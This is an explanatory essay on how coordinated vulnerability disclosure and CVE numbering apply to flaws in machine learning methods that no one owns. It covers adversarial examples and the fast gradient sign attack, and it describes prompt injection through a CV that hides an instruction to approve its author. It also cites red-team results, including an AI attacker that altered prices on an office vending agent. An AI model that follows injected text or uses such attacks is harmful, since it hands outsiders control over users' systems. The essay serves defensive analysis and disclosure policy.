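# Disclosing vulnerabilities in machine learning methods that nobody owns

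## How vulnerability disclosure relies on an owner

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security weakness in a computer system first to the people who can correct it and then to the people it puts at risk. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The policy is sometimes a written rule, but more often it is an unwritten expectation, such as that opening a document will not give its sender control of the computer. The word "flaw" is broader and also covers unsafe or otherwise unwanted behaviour of an AI system that breaks no security policy.

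In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the usual practice, the person who finds a vulnerability tells the affected vendor first, allows time for a repair and only then informs the public. This order matters because publishing a weakness that has no remedy can help attackers more than users. CVD depends on a company or a few volunteers being able to change the affected product. But some weaknesses of AI systems come from a technique, such as the usual way of training a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), and affect every system that uses it, whoever built the system. These method-level flaws may have no owner, meaning no party with both the authority and the ability to change the flawed thing. How much this matters depends on what an owner ordinarily does, which is much more than writing the patch.

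### One bug, from discovery to patch

Suppose a researcher named Mira is testing PageTurner, a document viewer from a company called Alder Software (all three are invented). She notices that a file with an overlong title makes the program write past the end of the memory it had set aside, an error called a buffer overflow. She then builds a file that uses this error to run her own code on the machine of anyone who opens it. Mira is the finder of the vulnerability, and if she reports it, she is also the reporter. The finder and reporter can be different people. For example, someone who analyzes malicious software may report a vulnerability that the software's author discovered.

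Mira needs somewhere to send her report, and Alder keeps a mailbox for security problems. Her report lists the exact versions she tested and the steps that reproduce the crash, explains what an attacker could gain, and gives the date of a conference talk she hopes to give. A 2017 guide by Householder and colleagues describes an acknowledgement within 24 to 48 hours as common. If Alder had published no address or had ignored her, Mira could have turned to a coordinator, which passes reports between finders and vendors and may publish its own advisories. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which produced the guide, has done this work since 1988. A coordinator can find the right engineer or help settle a dispute, but it cannot change PageTurner's code.

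Alder's engineers then have to decide whether Mira is right. They replay her file, watch the program fail, and ask whether the failure has security consequences or is merely annoying. Finders and vendors sometimes disagree about this, and the vendor's opinion carries weight because the vendor knows what the program was meant to do. The rules of the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program also give that opinion formal weight. The program runs an international catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability, normally one in a particular product, a unique number called a CVE identifier. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, each within a stated scope, and many are vendors that number the bugs in their own products. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), if a supplier determines that its product has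 a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, also gets the first chance to assign the number. If Alder refused to ask for a number or never answered, Mira could apply to MITRE, a non-profit that acts as a CNA of last resort.

To help judge how urgent the bug is, an analyst can rate its technical severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The analyst answers a fixed set of questions about how the attacker gets in, how hard the attack is, whether it needs an account or some action by the user, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. The PageTurner bug scores 7.8 on CVSS version 3.1. The need for the victim to open a file lowers the score a little, while the attacker's full control of the machine raises it. Householder and colleagues advise against hard cut-offs, such as attending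 only to scores above 7.0, because no scoring system is that precise. Still, the questions have definite answers here because PageTurner is one program with one well-understood use.

The repair takes longest. Mira's file shows one way to reach the faulty code, so Alder's developers have to look for others, and for copies of the same code elsewhere. CERT/CC has seen one developer reuse the same vulnerable code in several projects. Alder's developers check their source history and find that the overflow was introduced in version 3.0 and is still present in 3.8. Mira could have guessed at that range by testing old releases, but Alder can look it up. The company then writes version 3.9, which contains a fix, meaning a change that removes the flaw. While users wait, Alder can recommend a mitigation, such as turning off the display of titles, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful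 but doesn't remove it. According to the guide, a mitigation is at best a temporary solution, and a full fix is preferable in nearly every case.

All this happens under an embargo, an agreed period during which those who know of the flaw keep it from the public. Alder asks for eight weeks and Mira agrees. That is within the 45 to 90 days that Householder and colleagues gave as the normal range in 2017, which they treated as a starting point for negotiation. Keeping the flaw secret is risky because attackers may find it on their own in the meantime. The risk is justified because somebody is using the weeks to build a remedy, and the embargo naturally ends when that remedy is released.

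Before that day, the two sides exchange a draft advisory, the public notice that describes the problem and what to do about it. The CVE record also needs to be completed. The CVE Program requires it to name at least one affected product, and recommends that it list the fixed versions and classify the bug using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of weakness. "Buffer overflow" is one type, and any number of vulnerabilities, each with its own CVE identifier, can be examples of it. PageTurner's bug is one vulnerability with one identifier, and each unpatched copy on somebody's desktop is an instance of it.

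On the agreed morning, Alder releases version 3.9 and both parties publish. The deployers, the people who run the software, must then install the update. They range from a hospital's IT department to someone with a laptop. Vendors sometimes repair a bug without mentioning it, and deployers are far less likely to install such a silent fix than one that the vendor describes clearly. The CVE number also matters, because scanning tools compare the version of PageTurner on a machine with the affected versions listed under that number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, point out that the United States' National Vulnerability Database takes only entries with a CVE identifier. When federal rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, they therefore usually cover only those with an identifier.

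Alder has supplied an address, a verdict, a range of versions, a fix and a date. Some vendors are less cooperative, but CVD has ways to work around them. In 2004, CERT/CC responded to a vulnerability in the most popular browser by advising people to use a different one, which was controversial at the time. When a product's maker no longer repairs it, the CVE Program still calls for an identifier, with a tag that marks the product as unsupported. CVD can therefore proceed without an active owner, but these workarounds depend on what the owner left behind. An abandoned browser still has a name and a finite set of versions, and its users can switch to something else.

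### Four levels at which a flaw can lie

Spring and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how abstract the vulnerable thing is. The most specific level is configuration. For example, a Linux administrator might mistakenly let every user write to the directory that holds the basic system commands, so anyone with an account can replace a command with a malicious one. Linux itself has no defect. The next level up is implementation, the code a vendor distributes. Mira's overflow belongs here, as do most of the vulnerabilities people hear about.

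The level above implementation is the protocol, an agreed way for devices to exchange information. CVE-2019-9506, for example, identifies a flaw in the Bluetooth protocol. Even careful programmers will build a faulty device if they follow a faulty specification. The most abstract level is the algorithm, the mathematical procedure. MD5, for example, reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. An attacker can produce two different files with the same fingerprint, and so can deceive any system that relies on fingerprints to tell files apart.

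Flaws pass down these levels. In the early 1990s cryptanalysts found weaknesses in the Data Encryption Standard, then a widely used cipher. Protocols that relied on the cipher inherited the weaknesses, and so did programs that implemented those protocols. A program's flaws do not pass back up, so the overflow in PageTurner is no evidence against the file format it reads or against rival viewers. A lasting repair has to begin at the level where the flaw lies. If the flaw is in the Bluetooth specification, patching one brand of headset leaves it there for the next manufacturer. Products that inherit a flaw are not all equally easy to attack, because some may have a workaround in place or use the algorithm somewhere an attacker cannot reach.

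A flaw can have an owner even when it is in an algorithm rather than a particular program. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published the specification of MD5, and Spring and colleagues explain that such a body counts as the vendor for CVE purposes. MD5's weakness has its own CVE identifier, CVE-2004-2761. Ownership is a separate question from abstraction, and a flaw in a program can also lose its owner. Algorithm-level flaws have been rare, however, so the people who run the disclosure system have had little practice with them. Writing in 2020, Spring and colleagues put the last one that vulnerability managers had to handle at about 2008, when collision attacks on MD5 became practical.

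### One owner, many owners, none

People often use "AI vulnerabilities" to cover cases that have little in common when it comes to disclosure. The easiest to deal with is an ordinary bug in machine learning software. For example, TensorFlow, Google's code library for building and training models, had a memory error of the same broad kind as PageTurner's, and the error received the identifier CVE-2018-10055. The library has maintainers who can change its code and issue a new version, so the disclosure procedure is the same as for other software. Spring and colleagues see no difficulty for the existing system in bugs like this one.

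Disclosure is harder when several vendors share one bug. Suppose that Alder took the faulty code from a free library for reading document titles, and that forty other programs use the same library. Householder and colleagues call this a vertical supply chain, in which the library's maintainer produces the fix and each of the forty has to take it in and ship an update. In a horizontal supply chain, there is no common code to repair, so every vendor has to change its own product independently. Their example is the Domain Name System, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, where a flaw can affect a massive number of vendors. Multi-party disclosure, in which several vendors must be told and act, is slow and prone to leaks, and some vendors do not know which libraries their own products contain. These are difficulties of coordination, since the owners exist and a patient coordinator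 can find many of them.

A flaw in a technique may have no owner who can fix it. Gradient descent, a standard procedure for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model by small amounts to reduce the model's errors. CERT/CC has published an advisory, VU#425163, on a weakness in classifiers trained this way, but there is no obvious party to notify. No standards body maintains gradient descent, which has many variants, and the basic version for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. Spring and colleagues considered treating the researchers who first described it as the vendor, but judged them poorly suited to maintaining it. Nobody can release a corrected gradient descent that products would then pick up as an update.

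Every affected product has an owner, so the situation partly resembles a horizontal supply chain with a longer list of vendors. A company that trains a model owns that model object, the particular trained model with its learned weights, and can retrain it, put filters around it or withdraw it. Those powers matter a great deal, but they do not include changing the technique. The situation also differs from a horizontal chain in two other ways that adding staff would not fix. Vendors in a horizontal chain each have a repair they can make, whereas Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no secure method of training a model with gradient descent was known. They also noted that no list exists of which products use which algorithms, so a coordinator could not identify all the vendors to warn.

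If Mira had found a weakness in a technique that nobody owns, she would have had no owner to report it to and no engineers to decide whether it counted as a vulnerability. She could not have named the first or last affected version. An embargo would have had no obvious end, because no one would have been preparing a release. It is then unclear what can replace the owner, though it need not be a single body. Alder did several jobs because it controlled the code. Where nobody controls the technique, those jobs may have to go to different parties, or some may go undone.

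## How a flaw can lie in a method instead of a product

CERT/CC published its advisory on gradient descent, VU#425163, on 19 March 2020. The advisory has the same layout as CERT/CC's notices about faulty programs, with headings for the impact, the solution and the affected vendors. But under the vendor heading, CERT/CC explains that the information is generic and describes no specific instance of the problem, so it has notified no vendors and lists none.

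The advisory concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies them. CERT/CC gives three illustrations. An attacker can make a speech recogniser transcribe an audio clip of their choice as any sentence they like. Someone wearing specially made eyeglass frames can make a face recogniser identify them as another person. In March 2019, researchers made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on the road surface of a closed course. According to CERT/CC, the known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

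### What training leaves open

CERT/CC defines the weakness mathematically, starting from the aim of training. Let $x$ be an input written as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and let $y$ be its correct label. A neural network $f(\theta, x)$ turns the input into a label, and its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the output is. The aim is to find the $\theta$ that makes the loss as small as possible on average:

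$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(f(\theta,x),\,y\big)$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the inputs the network is likely to receive. Finding the exact minimum is usually too hard, so developers use gradient descent to find a good enough approximation, $\hat\theta$. CERT/CC's claim is about the fitted network $f(\hat\theta, \cdot)$. An attacker can take an input $x$ that the network labels $y$ and find an input $x'$ that differs from $x$ by less than some small amount $\epsilon$ but receives a different label.

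A low average loss doesn't prevent this, because it only means that the network does well on naturally occurring inputs. Inputs like $x'$, which somebody has to search for, almost never occur naturally, so they add almost nothing to the average, and training does little to correct the network's errors on them.

Researchers often limit the size of the change an attacker can make to an input because this makes the mathematics tractable. Spring and colleagues doubt that many real attackers face such a limit, since someone who can alter a file at all can usually alter it as much as they like. The stickers in front of the Tesla, for example, were in plain view. Small changes are still informative, because if a classifier changes its answer when a person can see no difference, it is evidently relying on something other than what people look at.

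CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, only mitigations. Its main recommendation is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and adds them, correctly labelled, to the training data. This makes attacks considerably harder but doesn't rule them out. CERT/CC also recommends placing the model inside a wider system that protects it from manipulation. It warns that cleaning up inputs beforehand, or hiding the information an attacker would use to search for $x'$, doesn't work against an attacker who knows about the defence.

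### A thousand small changes

A classifier far simpler than a neural network shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose a machine sorts tomatoes from pictures of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it labels the tomato ripe. One tomato scores +1.5, so the machine labels it ripe.

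An attacker who knows the weights now changes every pixel by 0.02, about five steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens pixels with a positive weight and brightens pixels with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002. The 1,000 changes together lower it by 2.0, from +1.5 to −0.5, so the machine labels the tomato unripe, even though the two pictures look much the same to a person.

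The attack works because all the changes push the score in the same direction. If the attacker had moved each pixel up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have shifted by only about 0.06. The number of pixels also matters. With ten pixels instead of 1,000, the best attack that changed each pixel by 0.02 would have moved the score by only 0.02. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule: if each of $n$ inputs moves by $\epsilon$ and the weights have an average size of $m$, the score can change by $\epsilon m n$. The total therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each input stays the same.

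The smallest change per pixel that can bring this tomato to the boundary is its score divided by the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is 1.5 / 100, or 0.015. A formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) doubles that amount, which would change the score from 1.5 to -1.5. An attacker limited to 0.01 per pixel could not flip this label, so CERT/CC's definition is a little too strong where it lets $\epsilon$ be "arbitrary". Still, the necessary change is often too small for people to notice or care about, which is enough for the attacker.

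Neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. An attacker can therefore calculate, for each input number, which direction raises the loss, and then move every number by $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(\hat\theta,x),\,y)\big)$$

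They called this the fast gradient sign method and tried it on images of handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a visible change that still leaves the digits readable to a person. One neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Whether gradient descent is the cause

The tomato calculation did not depend on how the machine got its weights. The attack would have worked just as well if an engineer had typed them in by hand. This is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's statement in VU#425163 that the vulnerability results from using gradient descent.

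Other kinds of classifier help to test that attribution. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted inputs much as the tomato sorter does. Its error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, so the problem doesn't require a deep network. Gradient descent could still be the cause, because they had used it to train the model. But with a modest penalty on large weights, the loss in logistic regression has a single lowest point, so any competent training procedure would produce the same weights and therefore the same weakness.

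*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) provides stronger evidence by comparing five techniques on the same kind of digits. Two were a deep network and logistic regression. The third was a support vector machine, which separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and the fourth was a decision tree, which classifies images through a series of yes-or-no tests. The fifth, nearest neighbours, has no training stage and labels each image by looking up the most similar stored examples. Adversarial examples worked against all five. Of the images altered to mislead the logistic regression model, the support vector machine mislabelled 91.43% and the decision tree 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to mislead with images designed for a different technique, mislabelling between 0.82% and 38.27% of them.

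CERT/CC's main recommendation, adversarial training, also suggests that gradient descent itself is not the flaw, since developers use gradient descent for that too. With a different objective, the same procedure produces a more resistant network. CERT/CC notes that other machine learning systems exist and that it deliberately limited the advisory to one algorithm. The warning is sound for the networks it covers, but it seems to tie the vulnerability to how they were trained, when models trained in other ways can be vulnerable too.

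The choice of classifier makes some difference. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) studied attacks that use gradient descent to search for adversarial examples. The targets were support vector machines in which each stored example has an influence that fades with distance. Making the influence fade faster made attacks succeed much less often, with no loss of accuracy. The search often got stuck in flat regions where it had no slope to follow, so its failure didn't show that there were no adversarial examples to find. Han and Rubinstein devised another search method that did better when there were more than two classes.

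### Brittle features, bugs and who could repair them

If gradient descent isn't the cause, one candidate is the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a rival explanation that puts the cause largely in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

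$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

For a classifier that judges whether tomatoes are ripe, overall redness would be a robust feature. A faint speckle that happens to go with ripeness might predict it just as well in ordinary pictures, yet an attacker could erase or reverse the speckle without anyone noticing. Standard training favours whatever predicts the label, so the classifier will use both. On this account, the classifier has picked up real patterns that people don't see and has made no mistake by the standard its developer set.

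The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, altered each one very slightly so that an existing model misclassified it, and relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the result is a set of mislabelled pictures, such as dogs marked as cats. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when they had replaced each class with a fixed other one. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also hold in ordinary photographs, because the new classifier had little else to learn from.

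In a second experiment, they used an adversarially trained model to rebuild the photographs so that mostly robust features remained. Standard training on the rebuilt set produced a fairly resistant classifier, and they concluded that the vulnerability doesn't stem from a particular type of model or training method. This experiment has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, allowing changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel. Under attack, the classifier trained on rebuilt images got only 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the rebuilt images still contained brittle features.

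Crawford and colleagues also argue that some adversarial examples are bugs. For each model they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting points, and checked whether adversarial examples for the original also changed the others' answers. When they allowed only very small changes to the input, a sizeable share of the examples had almost no effect on the other four models. These examples exploited quirks in one set of weights. With larger changes, the attacks mostly exploited brittle features that all the models had learned. Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that brittle features were the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate and an attacker exploits the overlap. Each account could be right about some adversarial examples.

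The cause of the flaw determines who could repair it. If gradient descent were at fault, the maintainers of the main training libraries could adopt a better procedure and everyone else could retrain their models. But if the cause is near-linear behaviour, the people who design network architectures would have to fix it. Goodfellow and colleagues expected them to face a trade-off, because the less linear designs that resist attack are harder to train.

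If the fault lies in brittle features, a better training procedure may only help the model learn those features faster. For each task, somebody has to decide which changes to an input should make no difference, and build that decision into the data or the loss. Adversarial training does this by replacing the average loss with the average of the worst loss within the permitted changes. The developer of each model is best placed to make this decision, so each model would need its own repair. A bug confined to one set of weights would be the easiest to disclose, because the model's owner could retrain it and nobody else would need to know.

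### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prompt injection is also a flaw in a method. An application built on a language model usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, and material such as an email or a web page into one sequence of text for the model to read. In prompt injection, somebody places text in that material and the model follows it as an instruction.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the best short account of the mechanism. In his example, a recruiter asks a language model to score job applications. One applicant hides an instruction to approve them in their CV, and the model follows it. The applicant never had access to the recruiter's system and only wrote a document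 that it later processed.

Security engineers tend to compare this to SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes the command with a blank in it, and the database treats whatever fills the blank only as a value. This protects even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because the database engine handles commands and values differently.

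Prompts have no such blank. Developers can put markers around the CV to show that it is only data, and train the model to ignore instructions between them. David C recommends such measures because they make attacks harder. But the model processes the markers, the instructions and the CV as tokens in the same sequence, and it learned its tendency to ignore text between the markers from examples. An application can stop outsiders from forging the markers, but it can't guarantee what the model will do with the text inside them. Blocking suspicious phrases is even weaker, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

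A strict separation between instructions and other text might not be desirable. People ask language models to follow the steps in a manual or deal with the requests in an email, and the model then needs to act on instructions in the material. Whether a sentence should be treated as an instruction depends on what the user wants, which no marker can fully determine in advance.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can correct an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He also puts part of the fault with application developers, who mix their instructions with untrusted text and then treat the output as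 if the model reliably separated the two. Each developer can stop relying on that separation, but nobody owns the underlying method, next-token prediction.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Attackers often need no access to the model they want to mislead, because many attacks developed on one model transfer to others. Papernot and colleagues measured how often a second model also misclassified adversarial examples made for the first. They divided their training images into five separate sets and trained a model on each. More than 94% of the examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between deep networks, even though the models shared no training images. Papernot and colleagues then sent 800 queries to each of two commercial services and trained substitute models on the answers. Examples made for the substitutes misled Amazon's classifier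 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

The tomato sorter shows how this could happen. A rival firm that trains on its own tomatoes will probably arrive at similar weights, because ripe tomatoes look alike everywhere. Suppose the rival's weights are the same size and 900 of the 1,000 have the same sign as in the original machine. The attacker's altered picture lowers the rival's score by 1.8 through those 900 pixels and raises it by 0.2 through the other 100. If the tomato scored +1.5 on the rival's machine too, it now scores −0.1, and the attack has transferred. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar linear account of transfer, in which models converge on much the same linear classifier and so share its weaknesses.

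Ilyas and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by studying brittle features. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs, which had all been altered using one original model. Attacks on that model transferred most often to the designs that learned most from the photographs, as one would expect if attacks transfer because models learn the same brittle features. However, the bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified are mostly confined to one model. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), it is also much harder to transfer an attack that produces a particular wrong answer than one that causes any error, which transfers easily.

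Something similar probably applies to language models. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text and then to follow instructions, so wording that works as an instruction for one model has a fair chance of working for another. The evidence that the weakness is widespread is stronger than the evidence that any particular attack will transfer. Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Every model failed some of the time, with attack success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The attacker in these tests was the person typing, so they measured resistance to a hostile user more than to a hidden sentence in a document.

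The models also differed widely in their vulnerability to each type of tactic, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Switching on reasoning mode in one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. An attack that works on one product is therefore a reason to suspect the others, but a poor guide to how vulnerable each one is.

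### How well models resist attacks

Adversarial training is still a partial defence for image classifiers. In 2014 it lowered the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 81.4%. The adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues tested in 2026 gave the wrong answer for more than a third of the images under attack, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the attacks and images were different.

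Defences for language models looked strong for a while because researchers tested them with weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original tests had found success rates near zero. Any attack success rate reported later therefore depends heavily on who chose the attacks and how hard they tried.

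In 2026 the large developers began to report much better results. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests, which had become too easy to be informative. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack them. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes another model fail, and the other models earn one for resisting while still finishing their tasks, so both sides improve together. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it tried against the older GPT-5.1. It also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of one item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

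OpenAI then trained its newer models on GPT-Red's attacks. Anthropic published its results for Claude Opus 5 in a system card, a document that a developer releases with a model to describe its tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) report the main figures. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports those for OpenAI's later GPT-6 Sol. An "indirect" injection arrives in material the model reads, as with the CV, and the other injections in OpenAI's tests are "direct".

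| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% | Help Net Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan indirect test, 15 attempts | 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect test, 1 attempt | 0.2% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser test, model alone | 3.7% | The Decoder |
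| Claude Opus 5 | Browser test, with added safeguards | 0 in 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect test | 2.87% | Cross |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the result depends on the test. OpenAI ran the test that produced the very low figure, and the attacker's methods had been part of the model's training. The 20.0% comes from a comparison published by a competitor, and The Space Lab is a minor outlet, so that number also needs some caution. The tests also differ in the kind of attack and the number of tries. More tries can help the attacker. Against Claude Opus 5, going from one attempt to fifteen raised the attacker's chances tenfold.

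These are large improvements, and an attacker in late 2026 has a much harder job than one in 2025. But some attacks still succeed, and even a low success rate adds up when a model reads a lot of text. If GPT-6 Sol read 1,000 hostile documents like those in OpenAI's test, about 29 would succeed. The result of no successes in 129 scenarios is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the true rate were 2%. That result also depended on safeguards outside the model, which scanned incoming text for hidden instructions and blocked dangerous actions.

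It is also unclear whether more training of the same kind will help much. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that training on more injection attacks had left agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

### When a flaw is inherent

People often call these flaws inherent, which could mean anything from "hard to repair" to "impossible to avoid". Spring and colleagues quote a CVE rule for shared specifications that suggests a more exact meaning. Its test is whether there is "no option to use the functionality or specification" securely. For a method, the question is whether anyone can use it securely at all, or only inside a system that limits the damage when it fails.

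Whether a flaw in a machine learning method is a vulnerability depends on what has to stay secure and what the attacker controls. Spring and colleagues point out that stickers on stop signs were not a machine learning vulnerability before there were self-driving cars. Adversarial examples are also not a problem for a tomato sorter in a locked shed, where nobody can tamper with the pictures. A test for vulnerability therefore needs to specify a security policy and an attacker, and it should assume that the attacker knows about the defences.

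SQL injection is a flaw in how people use SQL, because a parameterised query keeps a visitor's text from becoming a command. MD5's flaw is in the method itself. It fails wherever security depends on its fingerprints being unique, however carefully it is used, though it remains adequate for detecting accidental damage to a file.

Gradient descent can produce robust classifiers for some tasks. If overall redness were enough to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, a developer could use gradient descent to fit a classifier that looks only at average redness. Changing every pixel by at most 0.02 could then shift that average by no more than 0.02, which would rarely change a label. The flaw lies in training a classifier purely for average accuracy on complicated images and then relying on it where attackers can alter the input. Adversarial training reduces this weakness but doesn't eliminate it.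 These failures reflect what people currently know how to do, and a future training method might avoid them. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a large enough network can represent a function that resists attack, and Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial tasks on which robust training produces a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

Language models fail the test when the policy is that a stranger's text must never direct what the model does. Demanding perfection is fair because an attacker can adjust the wording after each refusal and may need only a few dozen tries. A strong password can also be guessed with enough luck, but a wrong guess teaches the guesser nothing, and finding the right one would take an impossible number of guesses.

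Language models are still usable despite failing the test. If a model can only summarise a stranger's email for its owner, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also send messages and open files, the stranger may be able to do those things too, so protection has to come from limiting what the model is allowed to do. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

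## Whether an algorithm can be given a CVE identifier

CERT/CC is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it could have considered a CVE identifier for its gradient descent advisory in March 2020, but it gave the advisory only its own internal number, VU#425163. Later that year Spring and colleagues, three of whom had also written the advisory, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning algorithms got CVE identifiers. As part of this thought experiment, they checked whether the CVE Program's rules would justify CERT/CC in assigning one.

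Spring and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could be given a CVE identifier because researchers who study attacks on machine learning had no clear line of communication with the people who run the systems, despite having published over 1,900 papers on such attacks since 2014. The people who run the systems organise much of their work around CVE identifiers, so an identifier might give the two groups something in common to discuss. Spring and colleagues expected the researchers to be confused at first, and to wonder why anyone would number a flaw that had been public for years.

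### Does the flaw count as a vulnerability?

They used version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), which had taken effect two weeks before CERT/CC published the advisory. The program had no strict definition of a vulnerability at the time and left most decisions to the CNAs. It gave them three rules as guidance, each less binding than the one before.

Under rule 7.1.1, a CNA had to treat something as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, even if other companies disagreed. The Internet Engineering Task Force can act as the owner of MD5, but nobody can do so for gradient descent. Spring and colleagues thought this should not be a big problem, since abandoned software can also have vulnerabilities. A simpler reason for the same conclusion is that an owner's agreement was only one of the ways a flaw could qualify.

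Under rule 7.1.2, a CNA should accept a flaw as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy. It is hard to say what a classifier's policy is. Spring and colleagues suggested that the acceptable error rate might serve as one. An attacker who keeps supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare could push errors above that rate. They added that security analysts can find such policies hard to reason about.

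Suppose a company's mail filter uses a classifier to catch malicious attachments, and the company's policy is to tolerate missing up to 1% of them. In a typical year the filter sees 10,000 malicious attachments and misses 90, or 0.9%. An attacker now sends 50 adversarial attachments and all of them get through. The filter has missed 140 out of 10,050, or about 1.4%, which violates the policy. But if the attacker had sent only five, the filter would have missed 95 out of 10,005, which is still below 1%, so the policy would not have been violated even though every attack succeeded. A better policy would be that no outsider can choose the filter's answer, and it would count even if nobody had written it down.

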